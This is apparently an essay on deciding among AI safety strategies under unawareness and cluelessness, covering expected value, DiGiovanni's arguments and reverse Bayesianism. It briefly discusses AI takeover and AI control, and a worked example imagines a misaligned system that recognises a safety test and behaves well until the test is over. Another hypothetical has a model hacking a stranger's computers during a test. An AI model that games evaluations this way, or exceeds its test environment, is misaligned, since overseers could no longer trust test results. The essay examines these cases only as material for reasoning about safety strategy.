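# Choosing among AI safety strategies under unawareness

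## Choosing an AI safety strategy without foreseeing the outcomes

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious and lasting harm. People who want to contribute can fund or work on very different projects, and they have to choose before anyone knows how the projects will turn out. Most decisions involve such uncertainty, but here some of the most important consequences may be ones that nobody has thought of, or that people have thought of only in vague terms. Philosophers and economists call this condition unawareness.

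A constructed example makes the choice concrete. A donor can pay for one small organisation over several years, and she is considering four courses:

- technical research to lower the risk of an AI takeover, an event in which AI systems permanently take control of the future away from humans;
- a campaign for a pause in AI development;
- advocacy for the welfare of digital minds, that is, AI systems or simulated beings that may be capable of suffering;
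- none of these, in which case she spends the money on her family and friends.

Her aim is impartial altruism, which means giving weight to the welfare of everyone her choice affects, however distant they are in space or time. She can have this aim without believing that only consequences matter in ethics. As Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), any plausible moral theory treats good and bad consequences as at least one important factor. So nearly everyone needs some way to compare consequences.

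The usual way to choose is to take the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by one's credence (degree of belief, written as a probability) that it will happen if one takes that option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the donor compares funding the technical research with doing nothing and can think of two outcomes. Either AI takes over, which she values at 0, or it doesn't, which she values at 100. Her credence in a takeover is 10% if she does nothing and 9% if she funds the research. Doing nothing then has an expected value of 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 100 = 90, and funding the research has an expected value of 0.09 × 0 + 0.91 × 100 = 91, so she would fund the research.

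Greaves separates two senses in which one act might be better than another. It is objectively better if its consequences are better, which nobody can be sure of in advance. It is subjectively better if it has the higher expected value by the agent's credences at the time of the decision. The subjective sense is appealing because the agent can work out which act is better from what she already believes.

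### Uncertainty and unawareness

The donor's calculation involves plenty of uncertainty, including about whether AI will take over. But she has a list of outcomes and a value for each, so she can trade them off.

The standard theory of such choices, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, assumes that the decision maker knows every state of the world that could affect the results and is ignorant only of which state is the actual one (Svetlova and van Elst, *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, 2014). Later economists mostly kept the assumption that every state is known, but they allowed probabilities to be ranges instead of exact numbers. For example, a person might put the chance that an untested coin lands heads somewhere between 45 and 55 percent (an imprecise credence) instead of at exactly 50.

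An unaware agent either can't list all the possible outcomes or can't say how good or bad the listed ones are. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, illustrates this with a stylised episode from Australian conservation. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or keep uprooting the plants by hand. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and misses the possibility that it becomes a pest and eats native plants instead. In the real episode, in the 1920s, the moth got rid of the cactus, though some other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly. The conservationist's reasoning is still flawed, because unawareness is a defect in the grounds for a choice, however well the choice turns out.

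Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness therefore includes forgetting a possibility, as well as lacking a scientific concept that no one has yet invented. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, uses the word more narrowly, for lacking the mental resources to entertain a proposition at all. For example, someone from an isolated people who has never heard of kangaroos has no view on how far north kangaroos live. He hasn't suspended judgement either, since that requires having the thought first. Steele and Stefánsson's definition seems more useful for choosing a strategy, because a possibility that the donor could have understood but didn't think of makes her calculation just as wrong as one she couldn't have understood.

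Being unaware of an event is also different from giving it zero probability, because a person has to think of an event to give it zero probability. Svetlova and van Elst cite the economist Burkhard Schipper's remark that it is nonsense to claim to assign zero probability to an event because one is unaware of it.

Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any of this calls for a new theory. In a 2021 paper defending the moral importance of the far future, they grant that overlooking an important distinction may change a person's expected values and therefore their decision. But they consider this precisely analogous to lacking a piece of evidence, which may also change expected values, and nobody concludes from that case that expected value is the wrong tool.

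The analogy holds for the arithmetic but is less convincing about the reasons for doing it. Suppose course B saves two more lives than A in one possible world, while A saves one more life than B in another world that is three times as likely. A is better because three times one is more than two, and the expected values just summarise a trade-off that anyone can see. When the agent hasn't spelled out the worlds, she has no such trade-off to summarise. She can still write down a number for "AI takes over", but it depends on a further judgement about what that phrase probably covers, which she has to defend separately.

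### Restricted and coarse awareness

*Real World Problems* (Paul and Quiggin, 2018) examines how people with a limited grasp of the facts should deliberate about big decisions. It distinguishes restricted awareness from coarse awareness, which matters for AI strategy because each leads to different problems.

An agent has restricted awareness when a possibility has not occurred to them. For example, a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) could help prevent pandemics and wars, so someone who has never considered that it might pursue goals its makers didn't intend would see a strong case for building one quickly. Considering that possibility could lead them to the opposite conclusion.

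The same can happen to the donor. Suppose she realizes only later that convincing safety research might make companies and governments confident enough to race each other, and that the race might end in a war with new weapons. She values the war at 0, like a takeover. Using invented numbers again, suppose her credence in the war is 2% if she funds the research and 0.5% if she does nothing. If her credences in a takeover stay the same, funding the research now has an expected value of 89 and doing nothing has 89.5. Her first calculation favored funding the research, even though it contained no mistake.

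In coarse awareness the agent has the possibility in mind, but in too little detail to say how good or bad it is. "AI takes over" is a good example. Write *t* for the value of a takeover and *h* for the value of a future without one. If the research lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, and the donor goes back to her two original outcomes, the gain from the research is

0.01 × (*h* − *t*).

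The phrase "AI takes over" covers futures with different values of *t*, and the gain from the research differs between them. With *h* at 100 and *t* at 0, the gain is 1. If the AI systems that take over are spiteful and *t* is −100, the gain rises to 2. If they would build a better civilisation than humans would, and *t* is 120, the gain is −0.2, which means the research does harm.

One can easily settle this by definition without noticing. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, lists among the possible catastrophes a disempowerment of humanity that leaves the future substantially worse than human control would have. That description makes *t* lower than *h* from the start. But a research project that makes takeovers less likely may also prevent takeovers that would not leave the future worse, if any are possible.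 And *h* is no clearer than *t*, because "no takeover" includes the repressive and long-lived dictatorships that, according to the same agenda, humans might create with the help of AI.

A rough description is good enough when the details it omits don't matter to the person using it. A gambler can ignore a die's exact resting position because only the number on top affects what he wins. But the donor cares about the welfare of every being in every future that her phrase covers, so the details she has left out are what she is trying to evaluate.

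An agent's awareness set contains all the hypotheses about outcomes that she has thought of. The catch-all is the hypothesis that something outside this set happens. Adding it formally completes the list, and the donor might even give it a credence, say 20%. But to calculate the expected value of each option, she also needs to estimate how good the outcome is likely to be under the catch-all if she funds the research, and how good if she funds the pause campaign. The description "something I haven't thought of" gives her no basis for either estimate.

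Whether an oversight counts as restricted or coarse awareness depends partly on how one writes the list of outcomes. Her list was complete in one sense, since AI either takes over or it doesn't, and the war she overlooked is one way for it not to. But to value "no takeover" she has to imagine particular futures of that kind, and she didn't imagine the war. On this reading, her oversight affects the value she gives to an outcome on the list, rather than leaving an outcome off it.

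People can be unaware of options as well as outcomes. The conservationist didn't think of a targeted chemical treatment or a different biological control. Steele and Stefánsson also describe the Icelanders who built the country's first hydropower plant in 1904, when the main alternative was importing coal. They can't have considered Iceland's contribution to climate change, which is one of the best reasons for their choice, and they presumably had no idea of today's wind and solar power. Svetlova and van Elst observe that economists have largely neglected unawareness of options and assumed that people know which actions are open to them. The donor may have a fifth option that is better than all four she is considering, and she won't find it by valuing those four more carefully.

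She can, however, have good reason to think that she is missing something. People can't name the particular things they are unaware of, but they can notice how often they and others have overlooked things before. The economists Grant and Quiggin built a formal model of a game in which players see that awareness differs between players and changes over time. The players take this as inductive evidence that they are themselves unaware of something. Such reasoning gives the donor grounds for suspicion but doesn't tell her which of her four courses to suspect.

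### Where the problem comes from

Formal work on unawareness began in economics and logic. In 1979 David Kreps modelled a person who first picks a menu of actions and later picks an action from it, and who may prefer a more flexible menu because she expects circumstances she can't yet describe. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern brought awareness into the logic of belief in 1988. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the standard models can't represent partial unawareness, because an agent in them either knows the whole space of possible states or knows nothing of it. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper offered one solution in 2006, a hierarchy of state spaces, some richer than others, in which each agent reasons within the space she can grasp.

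In their survey of this work, Svetlova and van Elst point out that these models assume a modeller who sees every possibility, and they question whether anyone could. Certainly nobody sees every possibility for advanced AI.

Philosophers have studied a related problem in ethics. Greaves considers a person who stops to help an old lady across the road. The small delay changes the timing of other people's journeys, then which children some of them conceive, and so everything those children do. These effects are far larger than the help itself, and they don't cancel out, because the sum of many independent positive and negative effects tends to be further from zero the more of them there are, growing with the square root of their number. But the helper has no more reason to expect better remote effects from helping than from walking on. If she therefore considers the two possibilities equally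 likely, the remote effects add nothing to the difference in expected value, and she can decide by the effects she foresees. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and regards it as harmless.

She does not think the same of what she calls complex cluelessness. It arises, as *Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves* sets out her definition, when three conditions hold for a pair of actions:

1. There is some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other.
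2. There is also some reason to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

A pause in AI development looks like a case of complex cluelessness. It might give researchers time to make later systems safe, but it might also let less careful developers take the lead. There are specific mechanisms behind both possibilities, so giving them equal credence by default is not justified. Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness may be less firm than she needs it to be. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

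At an Oxford workshop in June 2021, the philosopher Joe Roussos gave a talk called "Unawareness for Longtermists", which treated unawareness as a separate problem for people who think effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni applied the problem to AI safety in a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the third post, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, he argues that strategies can't be compared by their overall consequences once we take unawareness into account. One of his examples is AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even when their aims are harmful. It might reduce the risk of a takeover, but it might also speed up AI development, make companies complacent or draw people away from more useful work. DiGiovanni thinks any precise weighing of these effects would be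 arbitrary. If he is right, impartial concern gives the donor no more reason to pick any of her first three courses than to pick the fourth.

Unawareness and complex cluelessness often occur together, and unawareness is probably a major source of cluelessness, but either can occur alone. The donor could be aware of every relevant possibility about the pause and still be unable to weigh the evidence for and against it. Someone choosing a present for an old friend is unaware of many things that might follow from it, but she can still choose sensibly. The distinction matters because a person who rejects the idea of complex cluelessness, thinking she can always arrive at a definite credence, still has to explain where her credences about unimagined possibilities come from.

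A donor can work through the problem in stages. She can start by asking whether unforeseen factors could reverse her choice, how to revise her beliefs when a new possibility or option appears, and whether to value each course of action by a single number or a range. If the ranges overlap, she needs a rule for comparing them. She can also ask whether it would help to estimate what she hasn't thought of, wait to learn more, or set aside the effects she can't assess. If she still can't rank the four courses, she has to decide how to act without a ranking.

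## Checking whether unforeseen factors could reverse the choice

Nobody foresees every consequence of a choice, and usually this doesn't matter. In DiGiovanni's example, a person can know that the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing the height of either. Similarly, the donor can know that one option is better than another without a full list of consequences, as long as nothing she has missed is big enough to reverse the ranking.

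An unforeseen factor may not have to be very big to reverse her choice. In her first calculation, funding the technical research beat doing nothing by one point. A new catastrophe that she values at 0 would wipe out that lead if the research made it one percentage point more likely. The war she had overlooked was enough to reverse the result. She can't check catastrophes she hasn't imagined one by one, so she needs some general reason to believe that the research doesn't make them a percentage point more likely in total.

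DiGiovanni describes two such reasons, which serve as tests of whether an agent can ignore unawareness. The first is that the agent understands the processes that produce the consequences well enough to rule out large surprises. The second is that people have often made similar choices successfully, with only minor surprises. He requires both in his summary, but in his explanation he accepts a good record alone when the mechanisms are poorly understood. The second reading seems more sensible, since people took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

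### From a sandwich to a takeover

DiGiovanni gives the everyday example of eating a sandwich. Suppose, for illustration, that lunch is worth 1 to someone and her life is worth a million. Eating the sandwich is then a mistake if it adds more than one in a million to her chance of dying. She therefore needs grounds for thinking that no hazard she has never heard of adds that much risk, even though little is at stake in lunch itself.

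She has good grounds. Bread and digestion are so familiar that Occam's razor (the principle of preferring simpler explanations) counts against positing a hidden lethal mechanism. The record is even more reassuring, because if people in her country eat ten million sandwiches a day, a one-in-a-million hazard would kill ten of them daily, and somebody would have noticed. A hazard that took thirty years to act could go unnoticed for longer, which is one reason people are less sure about the long-term effects of their diet than about the immediate effects of a meal.

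A narrow AI safety goal also does fairly well. In another constructed case, a company finds that its chatbot reveals customers' addresses if a user asks for them in verse. The engineers want to stop this without making the chatbot worse at its job. Their knowledge of the mechanism is only moderate, because they trained the model instead of writing its rules and often can't explain its behavior. But they can reproduce the fault, retrain the model, and test the old and new versions on the same ten thousand requests. They can also restore the old version if users complain after the release. Retraining may still introduce a fault that their tests don't cover, but it would probably be a familiar kind that they would soon discover.

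This verdict applies only to the engineers' narrow goal. It is much harder to tell whether the repair is good for the long-run future. Fewer visible faults might lead the public to trust the company too much, or a better product might pay for the development of a more dangerous one, and running ten thousand requests won't reveal either effect. According to DiGiovanni, unawareness comes in degrees, which depend on the scale of the consequences that a goal covers.

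The donor's research on preventing a takeover has a near-term side too. Researchers can check whether a method stops a particular model from sabotaging a particular task. But the donor is an impartial altruist, so she also has to consider what happens afterwards. DiGiovanni lists some of the things this depends on:

- how systems smarter than humans would respond to safety measures;
- how the humans or AI systems in control would revise their values, and how soon lock-in would come, meaning an event after which the long-run course of civilisation is very hard to change;
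- whether several superintelligent systems would fight each other;
- how anyone would govern the settlement of space.

He adds possible dealings with civilisations elsewhere in the universe. Many readers will find these too speculative, but the argument hardly needs them. Nobody has ever observed any of the processes on the list.

Lock-in might come within five or ten years, but DiGiovanni argues that how hard this period is to foresee depends more on the number of unfamiliar pathways than on the number of years. If AI squeezes a century of technological change into a decade, the donor is about as badly placed as someone in 1900 trying to foresee the year 2000. He adds that some unforeseen effects are plausibly good and others plausibly bad, and that she doesn't understand the mechanisms well enough to say how they balance.

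### Whether forecasting provides a record of success

Nobody has a track record of improving the far future, because nobody has seen the results. Gregory Lewis suggests that success in forecasting other events might serve as a substitute. Superforecasters, the people who do best in forecasting tournaments, make good estimates about wars and elections without listing every path that events could take. Lewis observes that even snap judgements, including those of untrained people, comfortably beat chance. If intuition can account for so many unlisted possibilities in politics, perhaps it can do the same for AI strategies.

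DiGiovanni accepts that this is a reason to trust intuition more, but replies that geopolitical questions involve familiar mechanisms. How long the war in Ukraine lasts depends on armies, budgets, leaders and allies, and there have been many earlier wars to learn from. By contrast, whether a campaign for AI regulation would prevent or cause a lock-in of bad values depends on how a new kind of intelligent agent develops, which has no precedent.

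The forecasting record is still relevant despite this reply. Nobody has yet checked how accurate superforecasters are about 2027 either, but it would be silly to ignore their past results when judging their forecasts for that year. Evidence from one domain applies to another to some extent, but less so the more the domains differ, so it helps to look at forecasts about AI itself.

DiGiovanni points out that superforecasters' probabilities for some hypotheses about AI risk differ by several orders of magnitude, even after extensive debate. If one forecaster says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000, they can't both have weighed the mechanisms correctly. This is evidence that trained intuition doesn't reliably account for the factors that matter here.

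Even perfectly accurate forecasts of dates and of results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) would not answer the donor's main question, which is whether giving to the pause campaign would do more good than harm. A forecaster might know the month in which AI will first match humans at most kinds of work. To answer the donor, he would still have to compare the future in which she gives with the future in which she doesn't. Only one of these will happen, so nobody can score his estimate of the difference.

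The difference is also likely to be tiny. Suppose her gift changes the chance of a takeover by one in a million, up or down. A forecaster who usually gets such chances right to within two percentage points has not shown that he can detect a shift of that size. Errors that equally affect his estimates with and without the gift will cancel, but errors about what the campaign does will remain. Even if he knew the direction of the shift, he would still need to know whether any takeovers the gift prevents are worse than the futures that replace them.

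Good forecasts of dates can help in other ways, for example by showing that a project needing ten years would finish too late to matter. Lewis's argument also supports a different claim, that a best guess is worth following if it is even slightly better than chance. But the forecasting evidence is a weak substitute for a record of success with strategies like the donor's.

### Considerations that reversed or weakened a strategy

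DiGiovanni thinks the record is a reason to distrust the apparent case for a strategy, because people trying to do good on a large scale have repeatedly found considerations that weakened or reversed such a case. His AI examples rely on arguments for a reversal that haven't been established, although parts of some examples are well supported.

Raising the alarm about AI is the best-known example. People who warned early on that advanced AI could be catastrophic presumably thought that publicity would help. But the warnings may also have encouraged people to found AI companies, and some founders have cited the danger as a reason for starting theirs. The warnings may also have created excitement about autonomous systems and added stories about misbehaving AI to the text that companies train their models on. If safety is harder to advance than capabilities, and more people want to work on capabilities,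 the extra attention could have done more harm than good. The claim that the warnings made things worse overall is unproven, because nobody knows which companies other people would have founded instead, or how careful those companies would have been.

Support for a national AI project has a similar history. DiGiovanni recalls that in 2024 many people concerned about AI risk grew sympathetic to nationalising American AI development to keep the United States ahead of China. They already knew that this might worsen a race between the two countries. Some have since come to doubt that an American project would turn out much better than a Chinese one. Others have suggested that China may lack the computing power to win that race, in which case nationalisation might mainly help a small group seize power with AI. The case for a reversal depends on predictions about Chinese computing and American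 politics, so it too has been argued but not demonstrated.

The doubts about an American project could reverse the choice even though they reveal no new harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project gains 3 by keeping the lead in safer hands and loses 2 by speeding up the race, for a net gain of 1. If the doubts lead the donor to halve her estimate of the benefit from 3 to 1.5, the project has a net loss of 0.5.

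Displacement can have the same effect. Suppose a grant creates a research post worth 10, and the person who takes it would otherwise have done work worth 9, so the grant's net value is 1. If a new consideration lowers the value of the post to 8, the grant's net value becomes -1, although the research is still good in itself.

In some cases, the conclusion may reverse more than once. Faster technological progress has mostly been good for humans, but it looks bad if its main effect now is to speed up AI and leave less time to make AI safe. Yet Nick Beckstead, whom DiGiovanni quotes, concluded from his reading of a survey that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce total exposure to the most extreme risks. He added that the answer depended heavily on numbers that are very hard to estimate, and that other estimates could reverse it.

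In a July 2026 "ask me anything" thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked DiGiovanni for the clearest reversal he knew of, and he suggested one from animal welfare. Persuading people to eat less beef seems good for animals, but people may eat chicken instead. A cow provides far more meat than a chicken, so the switch can make many more animals suffer. The arithmetic is solid, but the conclusion also depends on how many people switch, which is a question for research, and on how much weight one gives to a chicken's suffering. Still, this case is closer to established than any of those about AI.

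The reader had set a high standard by requiring a confident estimate that a strategy was good, followed by an equally confident estimate that it was bad. DiGiovanni replied that careful people are never that confident about the far future, so such reversals will be rare in far-future questions whether or not he is right. He accepts a shift from a very uncertain estimate centred on good to a very uncertain one centred on harm. That's reasonable, but it makes each case weaker evidence, because a person who always thought harm was quite possible has learned less from such a shift than one who had ruled it out.

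Some side effects are easier to observe. In a hypothetical example, a company runs a safety test to see whether its model can break into computers. A mistake in the set-up leaves the model connected to the internet, and it breaks into a stranger's computers instead of the practice ones.

The testers would probably have imagined this side effect, because anyone who runs such a test has an obvious reason to keep the model away from real targets. But they lacked a detailed picture of how their own arrangements could fail, so this is a case of coarse awareness rather than restricted awareness.

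Such a breach wouldn't show that safety tests are harmful on balance, because that depends on how the breaches compare with the dangers that tests uncover before companies release their models. Small-scale mistakes like this one are also much easier to correct, since the company could find out what had happened and who had been harmed. A mistake about the long-run future might never be discovered in this way.

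### Whether past reversals mean more to come

DiGiovanni draws a pessimistic induction from the reversals he lists. People have often missed the considerations that mattered most, so people today are probably missing some too. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate this worry with altruists in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They would probably not have thought of promoting science, and might instead have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by force.

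The induction also covers discoveries that make earlier concerns look small. DiGiovanni describes a typical path on which someone starts out concerned about global poverty, then notices how many farmed animals there are, then how many wild animals, and then how many beings might live in the future. At each step, effects they had ignored seem to outweigh those they had counted.

One weakness of the argument is that it lists reversals but leaves out newly discovered considerations that changed nothing. Five reversals would be alarming among ten major discoveries but not among five hundred, and DiGiovanni doesn't give a count.

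The reader who asked about reversals in *AMA* also objected that people had thought of the danger of publicity, though they may have misjudged it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the phrase "attention hazard" by 2011. At a conference in 2015, someone told this reader that MIRI, an institute that gave some of the early warnings about AI, was doing more harm than good by drawing attention to the technology. The reader also remembered a time when effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, talked a lot about finding considerations that would overturn their priorities. He thought they found some new ideas but few big surprises, and that their discussions today are mostly more precise versions of those from 2016.

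Failing to find a backfire after a serious search is evidence that there isn't one, but how strong it is depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose the donor starts with a 50% credence that some undiscovered consideration would reverse her choice. If the search had a 60% chance of finding it, then after finding nothing her credence should fall to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

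If the search had only a 10% chance, her credence falls only slightly, to about 47%. A search for ways a new regulation could backfire within two years might be more like the first case. A search for the mechanisms of a civilisation that nobody has seen is probably more like the second, especially if the searchers share the same interests and habits of thought. The objection is therefore somewhat reassuring about near-term backfires, but offers little reassurance about distant ones.

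DiGiovanni replied that many of the reader's examples involve coarse awareness, where people knew about the dangers in outline but gave them too little weight because they hadn't traced the specific causal pathways. But if every underestimate of a known danger supports the induction, then much of the evidence for it shows only that people misjudge dangers they have already thought of. They could partly correct those misjudgments by investigating the dangers more carefully.

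Another participant thought the effective altruism movement was too young to provide good evidence and suggested looking back a thousand years. Alchemists looking for a way to live forever found gunpowder, and they could hardly have assigned a sensible probability to modern warfare. A third participant found such stories less compelling than they first appear, because research on how long the effects of historical events last generally finds them weaker than one might expect. But he agreed that failing to find reversals so far doesn't rule out future ones.

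Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disputes the contrast between everyday choices and cosmic ones. People making everyday choices also can't model the consequences precisely and are unaware of many possibilities, yet presumably they aren't clueless about what to have for lunch. So it isn't obvious why the same limits should prevent us from comparing AI strategies.

DiGiovanni answers that the limits differ only in degree, but that there is a principled threshold. A comparison fails when its result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Any reasonable way of filling them in favours eating the sandwich. For the donor's research, the details matter a great deal, because the gain becomes a loss if the AI systems that take over would build a better civilisation than humans would.

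Ngo's point could be taken further, since nobody has tried every way of filling in the details about sandwiches, and no model of lunch includes a hazard that nobody has thought of. But the record of success is evidence against such hazards even without a model, because people would notice ten deaths a day, whatever the cause. The donor has no such record for the long-run effects of preventing a takeover. Ngo is right that there's no sharp break between the two cases, but that doesn't justify the donor being as confident about the far future as she is about lunch.

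The threshold between them is still hard to locate. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument, argues that it is unclear at what point someone's understanding becomes too coarse for them to trust their best guess. The essay also rejects the most radical reading of his conclusion, that nobody could ever compare actions by their total consequences.

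A participant in *AMA* asked DiGiovanni what it would take to get past the threshold, and whether people would still be clueless about the value of building an AI safety movement if they had a good theory of movements that try to shape powerful new technologies. DiGiovanni said that enough information and modelling could in principle solve the problem, even though nobody can observe the far future, but he suspected that this theory wouldn't be enough. Even if it made successful near-term predictions, he saw no reason to expect it to predict the far future as precisely as needed. If its supporters relied on argument alone, the theory would have to capture an enormously complex web of factors and still be simple enough to use. He found it hard to be sure without knowing what the theory would look like, and he thought that sufficiently advanced AI might or might not overcome the difficulty.

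## Revising beliefs when a new possibility or option appears

People sometimes think of a possibility they had missed, and then they have to revise their beliefs. Suppose the donor has been dividing her credence between two outcomes. She gives 0.6 to "AI stays aligned", by which she means that AI systems continue to serve humanity as a whole, and 0.4 to "misaligned takeover". A friend then suggests that a small group of people might use AI to seize power for themselves. This had never occurred to her, and it fits neither description. (This example and the later ones about the donor are constructed, with invented numbers.)

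The usual rule for revising credences is conditionalisation. When someone learns that *E* is true, her new credence in a hypothesis *H* should equal her old credence in *H* given *E*:

P_new(*H*) = P(*H* and *E*) / P(*E*).

The rule redistributes credence that a person already has. The donor had never assigned a credence to "a human group seizes power with AI", either alone or in combination with anything else, so she has nothing to put into the formula. If she had assigned it a credence of zero, the formula would work but would keep it at zero. She also hasn't learned that anything is true, because her friend gave her an idea without any evidence for it.

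Steele and Stefánsson divide awareness growth into expansion and refinement. Expansion adds a possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones, while refinement splits old possibilities into more specific ones. In their example, a tenant is deciding whether to keep renting a flat or buy one, and has considered only whether the landlord will raise the rent. Her awareness expands when she realises that the landlord might sell the flat instead. She refines her possibilities when she realises that interest rates could be higher or lower in each of them.

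### Reverse Bayesianism

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for these cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. It applies to any two incompatible hypotheses *A* and *B* that a person already had in mind and gave some credence to. If P is her credence before her awareness grows and P⁺ her credence afterwards, then

P⁺(*A*) / P⁺(*B*) = P(*A*) / P(*B*).

Suppose the donor gives the new hypothesis a credence of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old ones, and under the rule she scales both down by the same factor. "AI stays aligned" falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and "misaligned takeover" from 0.4 to 0.32, so the ratio between them is still 1.5.

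The rule doesn't determine that the new hypothesis gets 0.2. If she gives it 0.05 instead, the old ones get 0.57 and 0.38. If she gives it 0.5, they get 0.3 and 0.2. Both assignments satisfy the rule, but her credence in a takeover is nearly twice as high in the first as in the second.

The case for the rule is that people shouldn't change their minds more than they have reason to. The tenant may think noisy neighbours are twice as likely as quiet ones. Realising that the landlord might sell the flat gives her no evidence about the neighbours, so she should still think noisy ones are twice as likely. Conditionalisation is conservative in the same way, because learning *E* leaves her credences given *E* unchanged.

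### When the new idea bears on the old ones

But a new idea may well be relevant to the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Then another friend points out that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He hadn't thought of that, and it should make an affair seem less likely to him, relative to the two just being warm friends. Similarly, when Einstein presented special relativity, physicists changed how likely they thought it was that everyone would measure the same speed of light, however fast they were moving.

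AI safety tests provide a similar counterexample. Suppose the donor started with a credence of 1/3 in "AI stays aligned" and 2/3 in "misaligned takeover". AI systems then passed a demanding set of safety tests. She thought aligned systems were certain to pass and systems heading for a takeover had a one-in-three chance. Multiplying each starting credence by the chance of passing gives 1/3 and 2/9, a ratio of 3 to 2, which is how she arrived at credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

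She now realises that a misaligned system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, so she raises her probability that such a system would pass to 2/3. The products are now 1/3 and 4/9, a ratio of 3 to 4, which gives credences of about 0.43 and 0.57. She has no new test results, but she has realised that the old ones were weaker evidence than she thought. Under reverse Bayesianism, she would keep her credences at 0.6 and 0.4, which seems plainly wrong.

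A defender of the rule could reply that "misaligned takeover" meant something else before the donor thought of systems that recognise tests, so no ratio between old hypotheses has changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply ad hoc. It also leaves the rule with little practical use, since the donor wants to know what to believe about takeovers, whatever the phrase used to mean.

Another possible defence is to divide the change into two steps. The donor first makes room for the new idea while keeping the old ratio, then revises the ratio as a separate piece of learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps to prompt the second. The two steps might still be a sensible way to do the calculation, but the donor would have to do the difficult part herself, which is working out how far the new idea undermines her old evidence.

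The way a person words his hypotheses can also cause trouble. In an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. He has a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in "lion". Then he learns that some of these coins may show Stonehenge instead. If he gives "Stonehenge" 0.1 and keeps the ratio between heads and "lion", each of them gets 0.45. His credence in tails is then 0.55, even though he knows the coin is fair. To keep heads at 0.5, he should take the 0.1 entirely out of "lion".

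The donor could make the same mistake about the seizure of power. Suppose that by "AI stays aligned" she meant only that AI systems do what the people in charge of them want. That hypothesis already included futures in which a group seizes power with obedient AI. She should therefore take the 0.2 for the new hypothesis out of the 0.6 she gave to "AI stays aligned", and her credence in a misaligned takeover should stay at 0.4 instead of falling to 0.32. Before she rescales, she should ask how she would have classified these futures if someone had described them to her earlier.

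### What is left of the rule

Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version. The ratio between *A* and *B* stays fixed if two conditions hold:

1. If she sets the new possibility aside, her credences in *A* and *B* are what they were before.
2. The new possibility doesn't favour *A* over *B*. Either it excludes both, or *A* and *B* have their old ratio on the supposition that it is true.

When the new possibility is an expansion, the result follows by simple algebra. If *c* is the credence in the new possibility, the first condition implies that the new credence in *A* is (1 − *c*) × P(*A*) plus *c* times the credence in *A* supposing the new possibility is true. By the second condition, that supposed credence is *k* × P(*A*) for some *k*, and the corresponding credence in *B* is *k* × P(*B*), where *k* is 0 if the new possibility excludes both. Both credences are therefore multiplied by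 (1 − *c*) + *ck*, so their ratio stays the same.

The conclusion follows from the conditions by logic alone, so Steele and Stefánsson don't claim that the restricted version is a substantive rule of rationality. It is useful as a check. In the donor's original example, the seizure of power excludes both of the old outcomes. If she also has no reason to treat it as evidence about which of them is more likely, 0.48 and 0.32 are reasonable. In the testing example, the first condition fails, so she has to reconsider the evidence.

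They doubt that any general rule of this conservative kind exists, because no clear line separates the credences that a new idea directly affects from those it leaves unchanged. A person also can't always adopt a rule in advance, because while she can plan how to respond to a future test result, she can't make a specific plan for a hypothesis she can't describe.

Economists have tried to keep more of the Bayesian rule. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) considers people who get a new idea and new evidence together. For example, a patient has credences of 1/2 in diagnosis A, 1/4 in B and 1/4 in C. His doctor tells him that C has recently turned out to have two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. He had no credence in C2 to remove, so Piermont has him first divide his credence in C between the variants and then conditionalise as usual. If he divides it equally, he ends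 up with 4/7 in A, 2/7 in B and 1/7 in C1. A remains twice as likely as B because the evidence rules out no part of either.

The rule doesn't determine how he should divide the 1/4. If he had given almost all of it to C2, his credence in A would have risen to nearly 2/3, and if he had given C2 almost nothing, it would have stayed near 1/2. The range of permitted credences is much wider when the evidence is compatible with all the old hypotheses. Suppose the donor learns that several governments have secretly signed a treaty on training AI systems, a possibility she had never considered. The treaty is compatible with both AI staying aligned and a takeover, so Piermont's rule allows her new credence in a takeover to be almost anything.

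Piermont assumes that the patient's old hypotheses already cover every possible state of the world, though in less detail, and that only evidence can change the ratios. In the testing example the donor rules nothing out, so his rule would keep her at 0.6 and 0.4, as reverse Bayesianism does, and the counterexample applies to it too.

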